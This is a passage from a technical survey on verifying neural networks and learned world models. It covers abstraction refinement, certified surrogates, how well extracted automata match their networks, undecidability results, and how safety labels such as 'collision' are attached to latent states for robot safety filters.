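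Unstable models also break the standard shortcut of finding the states from which success is certain and then maximising the chance of reaching them. In one of Bahmani and colleagues' examples, the strategy that maximises this chance succeeds with probability only 1/3. A different strategy guarantees success with probability 2/3, even though in the worst case it never reaches those states.

The algorithms for stable models were tested on interval MDPs of a drone and a space shuttle, with 787 to 7,200 states and up to 14.9 million transitions. Properties that combined safety with long-run goals took longest, because they need larger automata.

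## What happens when the abstraction is too coarse?

When a model checker finds a path to a collision in a sound abstraction, either the collision can really happen or the path is a spurious counterexample, which no run of the network follows. Smaller cells remove spurious paths, but shrinking every cell leads to state explosion. Using the spurious paths to find the few cells that need splitting usually takes less computation.

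### The refinement loop

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, developed this idea for checking digital hardware. Their loop has four steps:

1. Model-check the abstraction. If the property holds, stop, because it also holds for the original system.
2. Otherwise, take the path that the checker found and replay it on the original system.
3. If some run of the original follows the whole path, report a real violation and stop.
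4. If none does, split the abstract state where the replay got stuck, and return to step 1.

In one example, twelve states are split into four groups of three, and the checker reports a path through all four groups. Replaying that path on the individual states starts with 1, 2 and 3, continues to 4, 5 and 6, and then reaches only state 9 in the third group, which has no arrow into the fourth. The abstraction has an arrow from the third group to the fourth because of state 7, which the replay never reaches. Putting 7 and 9 into different groups removes the false path.

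State 8 could go with either, since the replay does not reach it and it has no arrow into the fourth group. Because of such free choices, finding the split that adds the fewest groups is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Clarke and colleagues simply put the free states with the ones that caused the false arrow. Their program checked a multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two other model checkers could not handle. It needed three refinements and found a bug that nobody had noticed.

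For a circuit, the program can compute exactly which states the replay reaches. This is rarely possible for a neural network, so a program usually replays individual points instead. If any point crashes, the violation is real. If thousands of points run without crashing, the alarm is probably spurious, but the sample may have missed a crash. Splitting is safe in either case, because the finer abstraction is still sound.

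### Finishing the one-neuron proof

The abstraction of h' = tanh(2h + x) had two cells, "negative" and "positive", and "hold" meant any input between −0.3 and 0.3. The checker reported that a hold input could turn a neuron storing −0.958 positive in one step. When the step is replayed with the actual equation, a hold input takes −0.958 to a value between about −0.98 and −0.92, so the alarm is false. The abstraction allows the transition because the negative cell also contains states above −0.15, the only negative states that a hold input can make positive. Splitting the cell anywhere between −0.958 and −0.15 separates those states from −0.958, and the midpoint of that range is close to −0.5.

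We therefore cut at −0.5 and, by symmetry, at 0.5. The ends of each cell again give the exact range of outputs.

| Input | From [−1, −0.5] | From [0.5, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| hold (−0.3 to 0.3) | [−0.98, −0.60] | [0.60, 0.98] |
| 3 | [0.76, 0.96] | [0.999, 1] |
| −3 | [−1, −0.999] | [−0.96, −0.76] |

Each range lies inside one of the two outer cells, so φ(F(h, x)) = δ(φ(h), x) holds for every state in these ranges. A two-state machine therefore matches the neuron for any number of steps, as long as the neuron receives only these inputs. An input of 3 or −3 sets the memory, which then persists forever under hold.

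The inner cells are still ambiguous. A hold input can take a state between −0.5 and 0 to anywhere from −0.86 to 0.29, a range that overlaps three cells. This does not affect the proof, because no run that starts in an outer cell enters an inner one. A neuron that starts at 0 enters an outer cell at its first input of 3 or −3.

A different cut might have needed more rounds. Cutting at −0.2 removes the first false alarm, but a hold input can take −0.2 to −0.10, so the checker would find a new path through the inner cell. A single cut works if it lies between about −0.91 and −0.31. The cut also determines how much disturbance the proof covers. With a cut at −0.5, the proof shows that the memory survives inputs up to 0.45. With a cut at −0.707, where the neuron's two fixed points meet and vanish, it covers every input up to the true limit of about 0.533. Fixed-point analysis can therefore suggest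 good places to cut.

### Merging neurons and splitting them again

A program can also simplify the network itself and refine the simplified version if it is too coarse. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) builds on a method that merges neurons in a way that never lowers the network's output. If the merged network never exceeds a limit, neither does the original.

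Their example has one input x, between 20 and 21, and two hidden neurons. The first has input weight 10 and output weight 3, and the second has input weight 1 and output weight 4. The network's output is therefore 34x, which is at most 714. Merging the neurons keeps the larger input weight, 10, and adds the output weights to get 7, so the merged network's output is 70x. To prove that the original output never exceeds 800, a verifier checks the merged network and finds a violation at x = 20, where the merged output is 1,400. The original output there is 680, so the violation is spurious and the program splits the merged neuron again. In a large network, it would split only some of the merged neurons.

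This loop must end, because enough splits restore the original network, but by then it may have taken longer than checking the original directly. To avoid some of these rounds, Cohen and colleagues also raise the limit on the merged network's output. The merged output is at least 1,400 and the original at most 714, so merging adds at least 686. The limit can therefore rise from 800 to 1,486, and the merged output stays below that because its maximum is 1,470.

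In this example, the bound of 714 already proves the property without any merging. The same is true in general, because the merged network's maximum cannot be lower than its lower bound. The merged network can therefore meet the raised limit only if the original's upper bound was already within the original limit. The new method finished 2,674 queries on small classifiers and aircraft collision-avoidance networks, while the older one finished 1,618. Much of that gain may come from computing bounds on the original network.

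### Replacing the dynamics with a certified surrogate

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, replace complicated dynamics f with a small network N and a certified error ε, such that

‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the region of interest.

The abstract system follows N plus a disturbance that can take any value up to size ε at any moment. Every trajectory of f is then also a trajectory of the abstract system, so a proof that the abstract system is safe also proves that f is safe.

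Here a counterexample is a point where N differs from f by more than ε. A learner trains N on sampled points, and an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of formulas has a solution, searches the whole region for a counterexample. If the solver finds one, the learner adds it and some nearby points to the training data and tries again. This may never succeed, because a network of the chosen size may be unable to get within ε of f everywhere in the region.

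For the one-neuron memory, a simple surrogate replaces tanh with a function that clips values at −1 and 1. Its largest error is 1 − tanh(1), about 0.24. From the cell [−1, −0.5], a hold input gives at most −0.7 in the surrogate, or −0.46 after adding the error. That is outside the cell, so the false alarm returns. If the cell's upper boundary is moved to −0.6, the same calculation gives at most −0.66, and the proof succeeds.

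With ReLU units, the surrogate network N divides the state space into regions with linear dynamics. Specialised tools can analyse these regions, but they rarely handle more than about a hundred. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) also tests surrogates with constant dynamics in each region, which are simpler but coarser, and smooth surrogates, which are harder to analyse.

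The solver is the slowest part of checking that a neural network stays within an error ε of the true dynamics f. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids the solver by cutting the region into boxes and replacing f in each box with a linear function plus a bounded remainder. If the verifier reports a point where the error might exceed ε, the program computes the actual error there. If that is within ε, the linear approximation was too coarse, and the program halves the box. This method certified a network for a seven-variable spacecraft model in 95 seconds, while the solver-based method had not finished after an hour.

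Most of these surrogates replace known equations, but Mathiesen and colleagues also tried the method on learned dynamics models. One network predicted 50 steps of a simple system with a mean squared error of 0.002, but the program found 29 points where its predictions were off by more than 0.1. It certified the remaining 99 per cent of the region. In another test, a network with 67,000 parameters imitated one with 4.2 million that had learned the chaotic Lorenz system. Checking whether the two stay within 0.6 of each other took 89 hours and used about 3.5 million boxes.

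### Training a controller on abstract states

Some false alarms arise because the controller chooses slightly different actions across a cell, and the verifier must bound all of them. *Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) removes this source by giving the controller only the cell. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the controller receives the intervals [0, 0.2] for position and [0, 0.02] for speed instead of the exact values 0.19 and 0.01. It therefore takes a single action throughout the cell, which the verifier can find with one query to the network.

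In one example, accelerating from a single cell leads to positions between 0.11 and 0.39 and speeds between 0.015 and 0.025. This box touches four cells, so the abstraction has four transitions from the starting cell. Smaller cells let the controller perform better but make verification take more computation.

Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022), in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, show how quickly the error bounds on an ordinary controller can loosen. In one two-variable task, the allowance for error in the controller's action grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth, while the allowance for the dynamics grew only from ±0.17 to ±0.46. Their own controllers have a fixed first layer that maps each input to an interval. On seven tasks with two to six variables, these controllers earned rewards comparable to those of ordinary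 controllers and took only seconds longer to train. Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify*, put the refinement loop inside training, so that a counterexample leads to finer cells and further training.

These methods assume that the environment's equations are known. With a neural world model, the verifier would still have to bound the model's predictions over each cell.

### A car that brakes by camera

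The September 2026 study *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* tests whether a car stops before it reaches an obstacle. The state consists of the car's distance from the obstacle, up to 60 metres, and its speed, up to 30 metres per second. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image and another chooses how hard to brake. Simple known equations update the state, so the learned world model supplies only the images.

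This model has about 29,000 parameters and turns a state and a latent variable into a colour image. The latent variable is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees. It rescales and shifts whole feature maps, so it changes the scene's appearance, while the state determines its geometry. An earlier image generator varied its images using random numbers with no physical meaning, so a proof covering a range of them did not correspond to any clear set of conditions. Here, the proof covers every sun height. It also allows the sun to jump between steps, which is sound but might cause false alarms.

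The method cuts the starting states into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second, and applies increasingly expensive analyses:

- Falsification simulates 5,000 random starting states and sun heights per cell. One crash marks the whole cell as unsafe, even if some states in it are safe.
- Forward analysis bounds the images, the braking and the next state, step by step. It verifies the cell if the car must have stopped before the lower bound on the distance reaches zero.
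- Adaptive refinement tightens the bounds and splits a cell into up to 36 pieces, all of which must pass.
- Symbolic analysis bounds several steps at once, so that it keeps the connections between them.
- Backward analysis computes which states could still lead to a crash, and checks that the forward bounds at an intermediate step avoid them.

The table shows which analysis settled each cell, for the colour world model and for an earlier grayscale image generator.

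| Result | Grayscale generator | Colour world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Safe, by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Safe, by tighter bounds and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Safe, by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Safe, by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Unresolved | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

On the grayscale version, the best earlier method had left 38 per cent of the cells unresolved. On the colour version, the new method resolved 82 per cent. It had analysed only three of the remaining cells, and the study estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The last cells take the longest; on the grayscale version, the first 80 per cent took 160 hours and the rest took 880.

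The "resolved" cells include unsafe ones. Under the study's equations, a car cannot stop in time from about 32 per cent of the starting states even if it brakes fully from the start, so most of the unsafe cells are not evidence against the controller.

The colour result also depends on replacing the original benchmark's attention-based distance-estimating network with a simpler one. In 10 GPU-hours, the method verified 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size, which estimates distance more than twice as accurately. The proofs also do not account for rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds.

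### Why the loop may never end

Clarke and colleagues' loop always terminates because a circuit has finitely many states and every group must keep at least one, but cells of real numbers can be split forever, so the loop may never terminate on them. In *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues extended the loop to hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with discrete switches. No algorithm can decide safety for all such systems. Tian and colleagues note that this holds even when the controller is a set of explicit rules, because such systems can simulate a simple kind of computer whose behaviour no algorithm can predict in general.

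With the one-neuron memory, the loop can run forever even when the property is true. Suppose hold inputs can be as large as the exact limit, √2 − arctanh(1/√2) ≈ 0.533. A neuron that starts at −0.958 then never rises above −1/√2. To prove this, the abstraction needs a cell boundary at exactly −1/√2, because at any other negative boundary the largest input pushes the state across. A program that always halves cells produces boundaries such as −0.5, −0.75 and −0.625, but never an irrational number, so it will keep finding false paths however many cells it makes.

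If the largest input is 0.53 instead, the boundaries at −0.5, −0.75 and −0.625 still fail, but the next one, −0.6875, works because this system has a small safety margin. Zhikun She proves that a refinement procedure for hybrid systems terminates whenever the system is robustly safe, meaning that a slight change would not make it unsafe. This guarantee has limited practical use because nobody knows the margin in advance, and a system with a very small one may need an enormous number of cells. Programs therefore usually stop at a fixed depth or time and leave some cells unresolved.

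Good splitting rules make it more likely that the loop finishes before then. Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, refine the computed reachable states only where they might violate the safety constraint. Their method verified a system on which other approaches failed or needed up to 60 times as long and 40 times as much memory. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) applies a similar idea to a single check of a network, refining wherever a counterexample turns out to be spurious. Weiss and colleagues' query learning also splits a region of hidden space only after a concrete conflict.

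The direction of the cut matters too. Mathiesen and colleagues nudge the centre of a box along each axis, measure how much the linear approximation's error grows, and halve the box along the axis where it grows most. They also treat each output separately, so a variable that affects an output only linearly needs few cuts or none. This helps most with physical equations, where many variables enter linearly. In a learned network, every input can affect every output nonlinearly, and the Lorenz model needed 3.5 million boxes even though it has only three input variables.

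## How is the abstraction's agreement with the network tested?

A sound abstraction is proven to cover everything the network can do, but an automaton built by clustering or queries is not, so its builder has to measure how closely it matches the network.

### Measures of fidelity

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines fidelity as the share of test strings that the network and the automaton label the same way. Accuracy compares the automaton's labels with the correct ones. The two measures can differ. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) reports that automata extracted from small networks sometimes classified long strings better than the networks did, so judging such a network by its automaton's accuracy would overestimate it.

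An extracted automaton can also have a high fidelity score and still be wrong in every case that matters. The first Tomita language contains only strings of 1s, so only one of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten belongs to it. If a network has learned this language perfectly and the extracted automaton rejects everything, they agree on 99.9 per cent of these strings but disagree on the only one the network accepts. If acceptance represented a collision, the automaton would never predict one. At length 20, the same automaton would agree with the network on 99.9999 per cent of strings.

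Merrill and Tsilivis drew half of their networks' training strings at random and half from the language. On test strings drawn this way, an automaton that rejects every string would score about 50 per cent. But sampling from the intended language misses strings that the network wrongly accepts, like the false email addresses that query learning found. For a world model, it would help to report agreement separately for the sequences on which the network predicts a collision.

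Long sequences are a harder test than short ones. If an automaton has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a wrong transition at each step and never recovers, it has a 37 per cent chance of still matching the network after 1,000 steps.

Wang and colleagues also test whether a network's label for a string changes when the string is altered slightly but keeps its label under a reference automaton. They measure the alteration by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. An extracted automaton can serve as the reference when the true one is unknown. Only a few of the networks they tested were robust to these alterations. Languages in which a single edit usually changes the correct label were harder to learn robustly.

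Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, extend this kind of test to sequences of numbers. A register automaton has finitely many states plus a few registers that store earlier values. With three registers, it can recognise a rising share price by checking that each peak and each trough is higher than the last. Their program learns such an automaton from a network's answers and tests it on fresh samples. It then determines exactly whether the automaton labels any sequence within a chosen distance of a sample differently from the sample. If it finds one, it runs that sequence through the network. Either the network's label changes too, which exposes a weakness in the network, or the automaton is wrong and the program refines it. An automaton that passes has a statistical guarantee, similar to Angluin's, for both its fidelity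 and the stability of its labels. Even then, the network may change its answer near some samples.

Networks that output probabilities call for a distance between distributions. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the Chebyshev distance

d(R, A) = max over w of |R(w) − A(w)|,

where R(w) and A(w) are the probabilities that the network and the automaton give to the whole string w. Long strings have tiny probabilities, so two models can disagree completely about them and still be close by this measure. Cross-entropy instead averages how badly the automaton predicts each next symbol, so it can hide rare errors, as local losses can.

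*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) learns automata from recorded runs of AI agents rather than from a network. It adds a score for precision, the share of invalid sequences that the automaton rejects. Without this score, a one-state machine that accepts everything would look perfect because it can replay every recorded run.

### What no algorithm can compute

All these scores depend on the test inputs, so computing the agreement exactly would be better. Weiss and colleagues say it is much harder to extract an automaton that accepts exactly the network's language than one that appears to match it. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove how difficult some comparisons are for recurrent language models, which give a weight to every string. The table lists their results for comparing these models with probabilistic automata.

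| Network | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of ReLUs, rational weights, exact arithmetic | Does every string get the same weight from both? | Undecidable |
| The same | Does every string of up to m symbols? | EXP-hard |
| Any computable activation function, with weights that form a probability distribution | Is the Chebyshev distance above c? | Decidable |
| The same, and also LSTMs, GRUs and finite-precision networks | Is it above c on strings of up to N symbols? | NP-hard |

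The first result relies on Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag's theorem that such a network can simulate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the digits of its hidden values. Marzouk and de la Higuera use a neuron that stays at 0 until the program halts. While it is 0, the network gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2^(n+1), and a one-state automaton gives the same weights. The network and the automaton therefore match on every string exactly when the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide whether that is true for every program. No algorithm can compute a distance between such networks and automata either, because a distance is zero exactly when the two match.

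Limiting the length to m makes the question decidable but EXP-hard, so in the worst case it takes time exponential in the size of the problem, with m written in binary.

Another of their theorems concerns a problem closer to a safety check. Given an ordinary automaton and one of these ReLU networks, no algorithm can always decide whether the network gives at least a certain weight to some string the automaton accepts. The automaton might, for example, accept exactly the sequences that contain a collision.

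The comparison becomes decidable if the network's weights for all finite strings add up to 1. An algorithm can list strings until the listed strings account for at least 1 − c of the probability under each model. No remaining string can then have a probability above c under either model, so none can make the distance exceed c. However, no algorithm can determine for every ReLU network whether its weights add up to 1.

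The NP-hardness proof encodes a logic puzzle in a probabilistic automaton and compares it with a network that assigns equal probability to all strings of the same length. The difficulty therefore comes from the automaton, which moves between states at random. The theorem does not cover deterministic automata like those that L* learns.

Finite precision removes the undecidability, because the network then has finitely many states and is a finite automaton. If two deterministic automata with m and n states differ, they differ on some string shorter than m + n symbols, so a program could check whether they are equivalent by testing every string below that length. But a network with thirty-two 32-bit hidden values can have up to 2^1024 states, so this test is infeasible.

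### Comparing continuations

One can still test the network's states in pairs, using the idea behind L*'s comparison of rows that two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, given in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020), a finite automaton can recognise a language if and only if the language's histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state for each class.

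Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, proposed two tests for networks that predict the next symbol in a sequence. Both require a known finite automaton that describes the real world. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the network allows the continuations that distinguish those states. In the main experiments, the network counted as allowing a continuation if it gave every symbol in it a probability above 1 per cent.

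Checking only whether the next symbol is legal can be very misleading. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns of 1,000 rows until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random without looking at the board makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because columns are rarely full, but it scores 0 at finding the continuations that distinguish two boards.

They then trained transformers on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of turns.

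| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location readable from activations | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with noisy distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues found the same weakness when they forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's turn with its least likely legal one. The shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99 to 66 per cent when they did this at 1 per cent of steps, and to 6 per cent when they did it at 10 per cent of steps. In the board game Othello, a network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and one trained on synthetic games did well, although the two had scored similarly on older tests.

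The same tests could check an extracted automaton by using it in place of the known one. A compression failure would then mean that the automaton had merged two histories that the network treats differently.

### What later work found

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the 2024 tests depend on an arbitrary probability threshold. They instead have an opponent play chess against the network and try to force it into an illegal move. On each turn, the opponent chooses the legal move that maximizes the probability the network gives to an illegal reply.

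A network trained on 10 million random games chose legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time on its test set, but an adversarial opponent still forced it into an illegal move in 97 per cent of 1,000 games. When the opponent instead played the legal moves the network ranked highest, the network made an illegal move in 17 per cent of games. A network trained on 16 million human games failed less often, in about 39 per cent of games, but this rose to 86 per cent when games began with 60 random legal moves. All 24 networks made some illegal moves.

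Balogh and Jelasity also trained a simple readout of the board from each network's activations. In one attack on the random-game network, about 86 per cent of the illegal moves were also illegal on the board the readout gave. The activations contained enough information to rule these moves out, but the network played them anyway. A map φ can therefore recover the right state from a network whose behaviour is inconsistent with that state.

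Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, re-examined the random-walk taxi network. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's location from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network usually chose the right turn for the new location. Most illegal turns came from interference between the representations of different intersections, which was worst late in long routes when the taxi was still far from its destination.

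These slips also affect the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues found that the activations gave the correct shared intersection in all 146 pairs of histories they inspected, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the destination further away while keeping the histories fixed lowered the score from 0.983 to 0.167. A failure therefore shows that the network behaves differently after the two histories, but not that it represents their shared location incorrectly.

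This makes it harder to decide which finite model to extract. A model read from the activations would be a street map without the illegal turns. A model built from the network's behaviour would include them, but might need extra states to track the length of the route and the distance to the destination. A safety check needs the behavioural model, because the network makes illegal turns.

### Proving that an extracted machine is exact

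In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) prove that their extracted machines are correct, rather than only test them. Their networks are controllers, not world models. At each step, the network reads one cell of an unbounded grid, writes a symbol there and moves. It learns from records of an expert program's actions, without seeing the program's internal states. The tasks are addition, multiplication and the simulation of Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that can run any algorithm.

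They also constructed a 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the 11-state expert on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones, so passing every short test does not establish that two controllers agree. In general, no algorithm can calculate a safe length at which to stop testing two such controllers, because the grid gives them unlimited memory even though each has finitely many states.

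One extraction method links hidden vectors that lie close together and treats each linked group as a state. If the same state and symbol lead to several groups, it merges those groups. If a merged group would need two different actions for one symbol, the method halves the linking distance and starts again. The other trains a network with probabilistic transitions until nearly all the probability goes to one successor, then keeps only that successor.

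The extracted machines have 17 to 182 states. Each proof pairs a machine's states with stages of the expert's procedure and checks that every possible step produces the same action and leads to another valid pair. Each proof requires between 50 and 1,509 checks, which a program can do. Induction then extends the result to runs of any length. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, wrote the eight proofs.

These proofs apply to the networks only under further conditions. For the linking method, one condition is that no additional run would change the extracted graph. The graph for binary addition stopped changing at the fourth of 100 sampled runs. The graph for decimal multiplication kept changing until the 1,870th of 2,000, so the evidence that it had settled is weak.

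For the probability method, let ε be the largest gap, at any step of any run, between the hidden vector and the exact state it should represent. Let μ be the smallest lead of the correct action's score over any other when the state is exact, and ρ the largest rounding error in a score. The network and the machine act alike forever if

μ > ε + 2ρ.

The gap can reduce the lead by at most ε. Rounding can lower the correct score by ρ and raise a competing score by ρ, which accounts for the 2ρ.

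After training, each transition in the arithmetic networks sent all but about 0.00000012 of its probability to one successor. These leaks could add up over the roughly 50 million steps needed to add two 5,000-digit numbers. If none of the leaked probability returned to the correct state, only about 0.2 per cent would remain there at the end. Several of the networks completed runs of this length correctly, which suggests that leaks don't accumulate this way but doesn't prove a bound for every run. With a world model, a model checker would take the place of the comparison with an expert, but these conditions would still have to hold.

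### Size, fidelity and readability

Minimising an automaton leaves one state per equivalence class. This reduced Papazov and colleagues' machine for decimal multiplication from 195 states to 182. Any smaller machine must make at least one mistake, because it has to merge two histories that lead to different outputs on some continuation. If a network has an enormous number of classes, an automaton small enough to read will therefore almost always be inexact.

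An extracted model can make its network look worse or better than it is. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the taxi network's routes. The map contained streets running in impossible directions, and they concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map. Beckmann and colleagues' results suggest that the network had learned the map well and failed mainly at keeping track of its location. Some extracted automata have handled long strings better than their networks, and these would hide the networks' faults.

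The refinement loop can correct some of these errors by replaying the automaton's paths to a collision on the network. If the automaton has no such path, the user has to rely on a fidelity score computed on data that may include very few collisions.

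## How are safety terms such as "collision" attached to latent states?

An extracted model can match its network on every transition and still give a wrong answer about safety. To check G ¬collision ("a collision never occurs"), a model checker looks up which states carry the label "collision". A latent state is a list of numbers, none of which means "collision", so someone has to supply a rule that assigns labels to latent states, and any proof about safety depends on that rule.

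Small labelling error rates add up over many steps. Suppose that at each step there is a 0.001 chance that the system is in an unsafe state labelled "safe", and that the steps are independent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one missed violation is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. The checker could still return a collision probability of zero, because it counts only labelled collisions. To reduce the chance of a missed violation to 1 per cent, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 steps. Confirming that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300,000 independent test states with no misses.

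Neighbouring states look alike, so real labelling errors tend to cluster. If the same errors came in runs of 100 steps, only about 1 per cent of 1,000-step trips would contain an error. The opposite mistake, labelling a safe state "unsafe", cannot hide a collision, but it can make the checker reject a safe system.

### Labels from the true state

In a simulator, a program can often compute from the true state whether a collision has happened. Delgrange and colleagues copy such labels into reserved bits of the latent code. Reed and colleagues instead find the region of a continuous latent space that corresponds to an obstacle. They sample points from the obstacle, encode them, draw the smallest convex shape around the encoded points and enlarge it. With at least 99.99 per cent confidence, the enlarged shape contains the encoding of every point in the obstacle. All the cells inside the shape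 count as unsafe.

They label a latent region unsafe if it might contain an obstacle, but label it a goal only if no state outside the goal can map to it.

The proof carries over only if the system's full state is observed, the labelled regions are convex, and the encoder belongs to a restricted class of networks. The method is also cautious, so it can leave safe behaviour unverified. On a system with six variables, Reed and colleagues verified the entire latent space without an obstacle but only about 47 per cent of it with one. Some trajectories crossed the obstacle's shape in the latent space although they missed the real obstacle.

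### A classifier on latent states

For many hazards, nobody can write down the unsafe region. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They labelled camera images by hand and trained a small network ℓ on the corresponding latent states, so that ℓ(z) is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

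This identifies spills that have already happened, but a robot also needs to know when a spill has become unavoidable. For this they train a value function V that satisfies

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z')] },

where z' is the next latent state that the world model predicts after action a. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. In a simulated task with blocks, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, while V turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. With a finite model, a checker could compute V state by state. Here one latent state can have 544 numbers, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning.

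They use V in a latent safety filter, which replaces an action when V at the predicted next state falls below a threshold. In the block task, the filter reduced failures from 36 to 20 per cent of 50 runs. On the real robot, it reduced the number of runs with a spill by 63.6 per cent for a policy that had learned a bad way to hold the bag. This is consistent with a drop from 11 to 4 out of 15 runs.

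They also tested the filter on a simulated car for which they could compute exactly which states were safe. The filter wrongly judged 0.3 per cent of all states to be safe. This is three times the error rate in the calculation above, but the test covered the whole state space instead of the states along a typical drive.

A proof that uses such a classifier needs it to be right on every latent state the finite model can reach, including states that come from the world model's predictions rather than from real images. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example where those predictions are wrong. The world model's training data had no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden region. When the model predicted a drive into that region, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so even a perfect classifier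 would label the predicted state safe.

They address this by treating unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree. A state counts as a failure if ℓ is negative or if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. In a task where a robot pulls the middle block from a stack, the policy failed in 41 per cent of 1,000 runs without a filter, 30 per cent with the earlier filter and 20 per cent with the new one. The new filter replaced 38 per cent of the robot's actions, compared with 7 per cent for the earlier one.

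In a car test whose training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states, but raising the threshold by 0.3 cut this to 43 per cent. Seo and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical guarantee that familiar transitions rarely trigger an alarm. The guarantee does not limit how often an unfamiliar transition is mistaken for a familiar one, which is the error that could invalidate a safety proof.

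*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares each predicted latent state with the one computed from the next real observation. It uses the differences to estimate a range for the model's error, then assumes the worst case within that range. The filter needs real observations, so it can correct the labels only while the robot is running.

### Images, sensors and words

Many world models have a decoder that turns a latent state back into an image, so one could label the image instead. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, label their training data with a rule on images. Their robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax counts as overheated when its average brightness in an infrared image exceeds 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C. A checker could apply the same rule to infrared images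 that a world model predicts. To prove anything this way, a verifier would have to bound the decoder's output over every cell, and the decoded images would have to show every hazard. In Seo and colleagues' example, the decoded image showed the car in a safe place, so this method would have failed too.

In *AnySafe* (2025), a user supplies an image of what the robot should avoid, and latent states similar enough to that image count as failures. A safety proof would need every unsafe state to fall within the similarity threshold, which is doubtful if the same kind of failure, such as a spill, can look many different ways.

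Labelling is much easier when the state variables already have physical meanings. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, the state includes the distance to the obstacle, so a collision is a distance of zero. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) applies this idea to policies. A large model processes images and instructions into a short context vector, and a network with two layers of 32 units combines that vector with readings from safety sensors to choose the action. The safety rules refer only to the sensors. For example, the robot must not move forward when something is too close. The verifier checks the rules for every possible context vector, so a certified rule holds even if the large model makes a mistake.

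Here the proof depends on the sensors instead. In the indoor task, the robot's 11 distance readings cover only the 180 degrees in front of it, so they would not show a forklift approaching from behind. The rules also cover only one action at a time, so proving that the robot never collides would still require a model of how the readings change.

A vision-language model, which can answer written questions about images, might do the labelling. It could also propose the predicates, the true-or-false statements used as labels, such as "the bag is upright". Nakamura and colleagues suggest replacing their hand labelling with such models but did not test this. The model's mistakes would affect the proof like any other labelling errors. Its answer would also have to be the same for every state in a cell, which is hard to establish from sample images. Other methods learn symbols from pixels without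 language. For example, Pan and colleagues' robot policies cluster camera images and joint positions into symbols, but the symbols have no names, so someone would still have to decide which ones mean danger.

### Reading a label and using it

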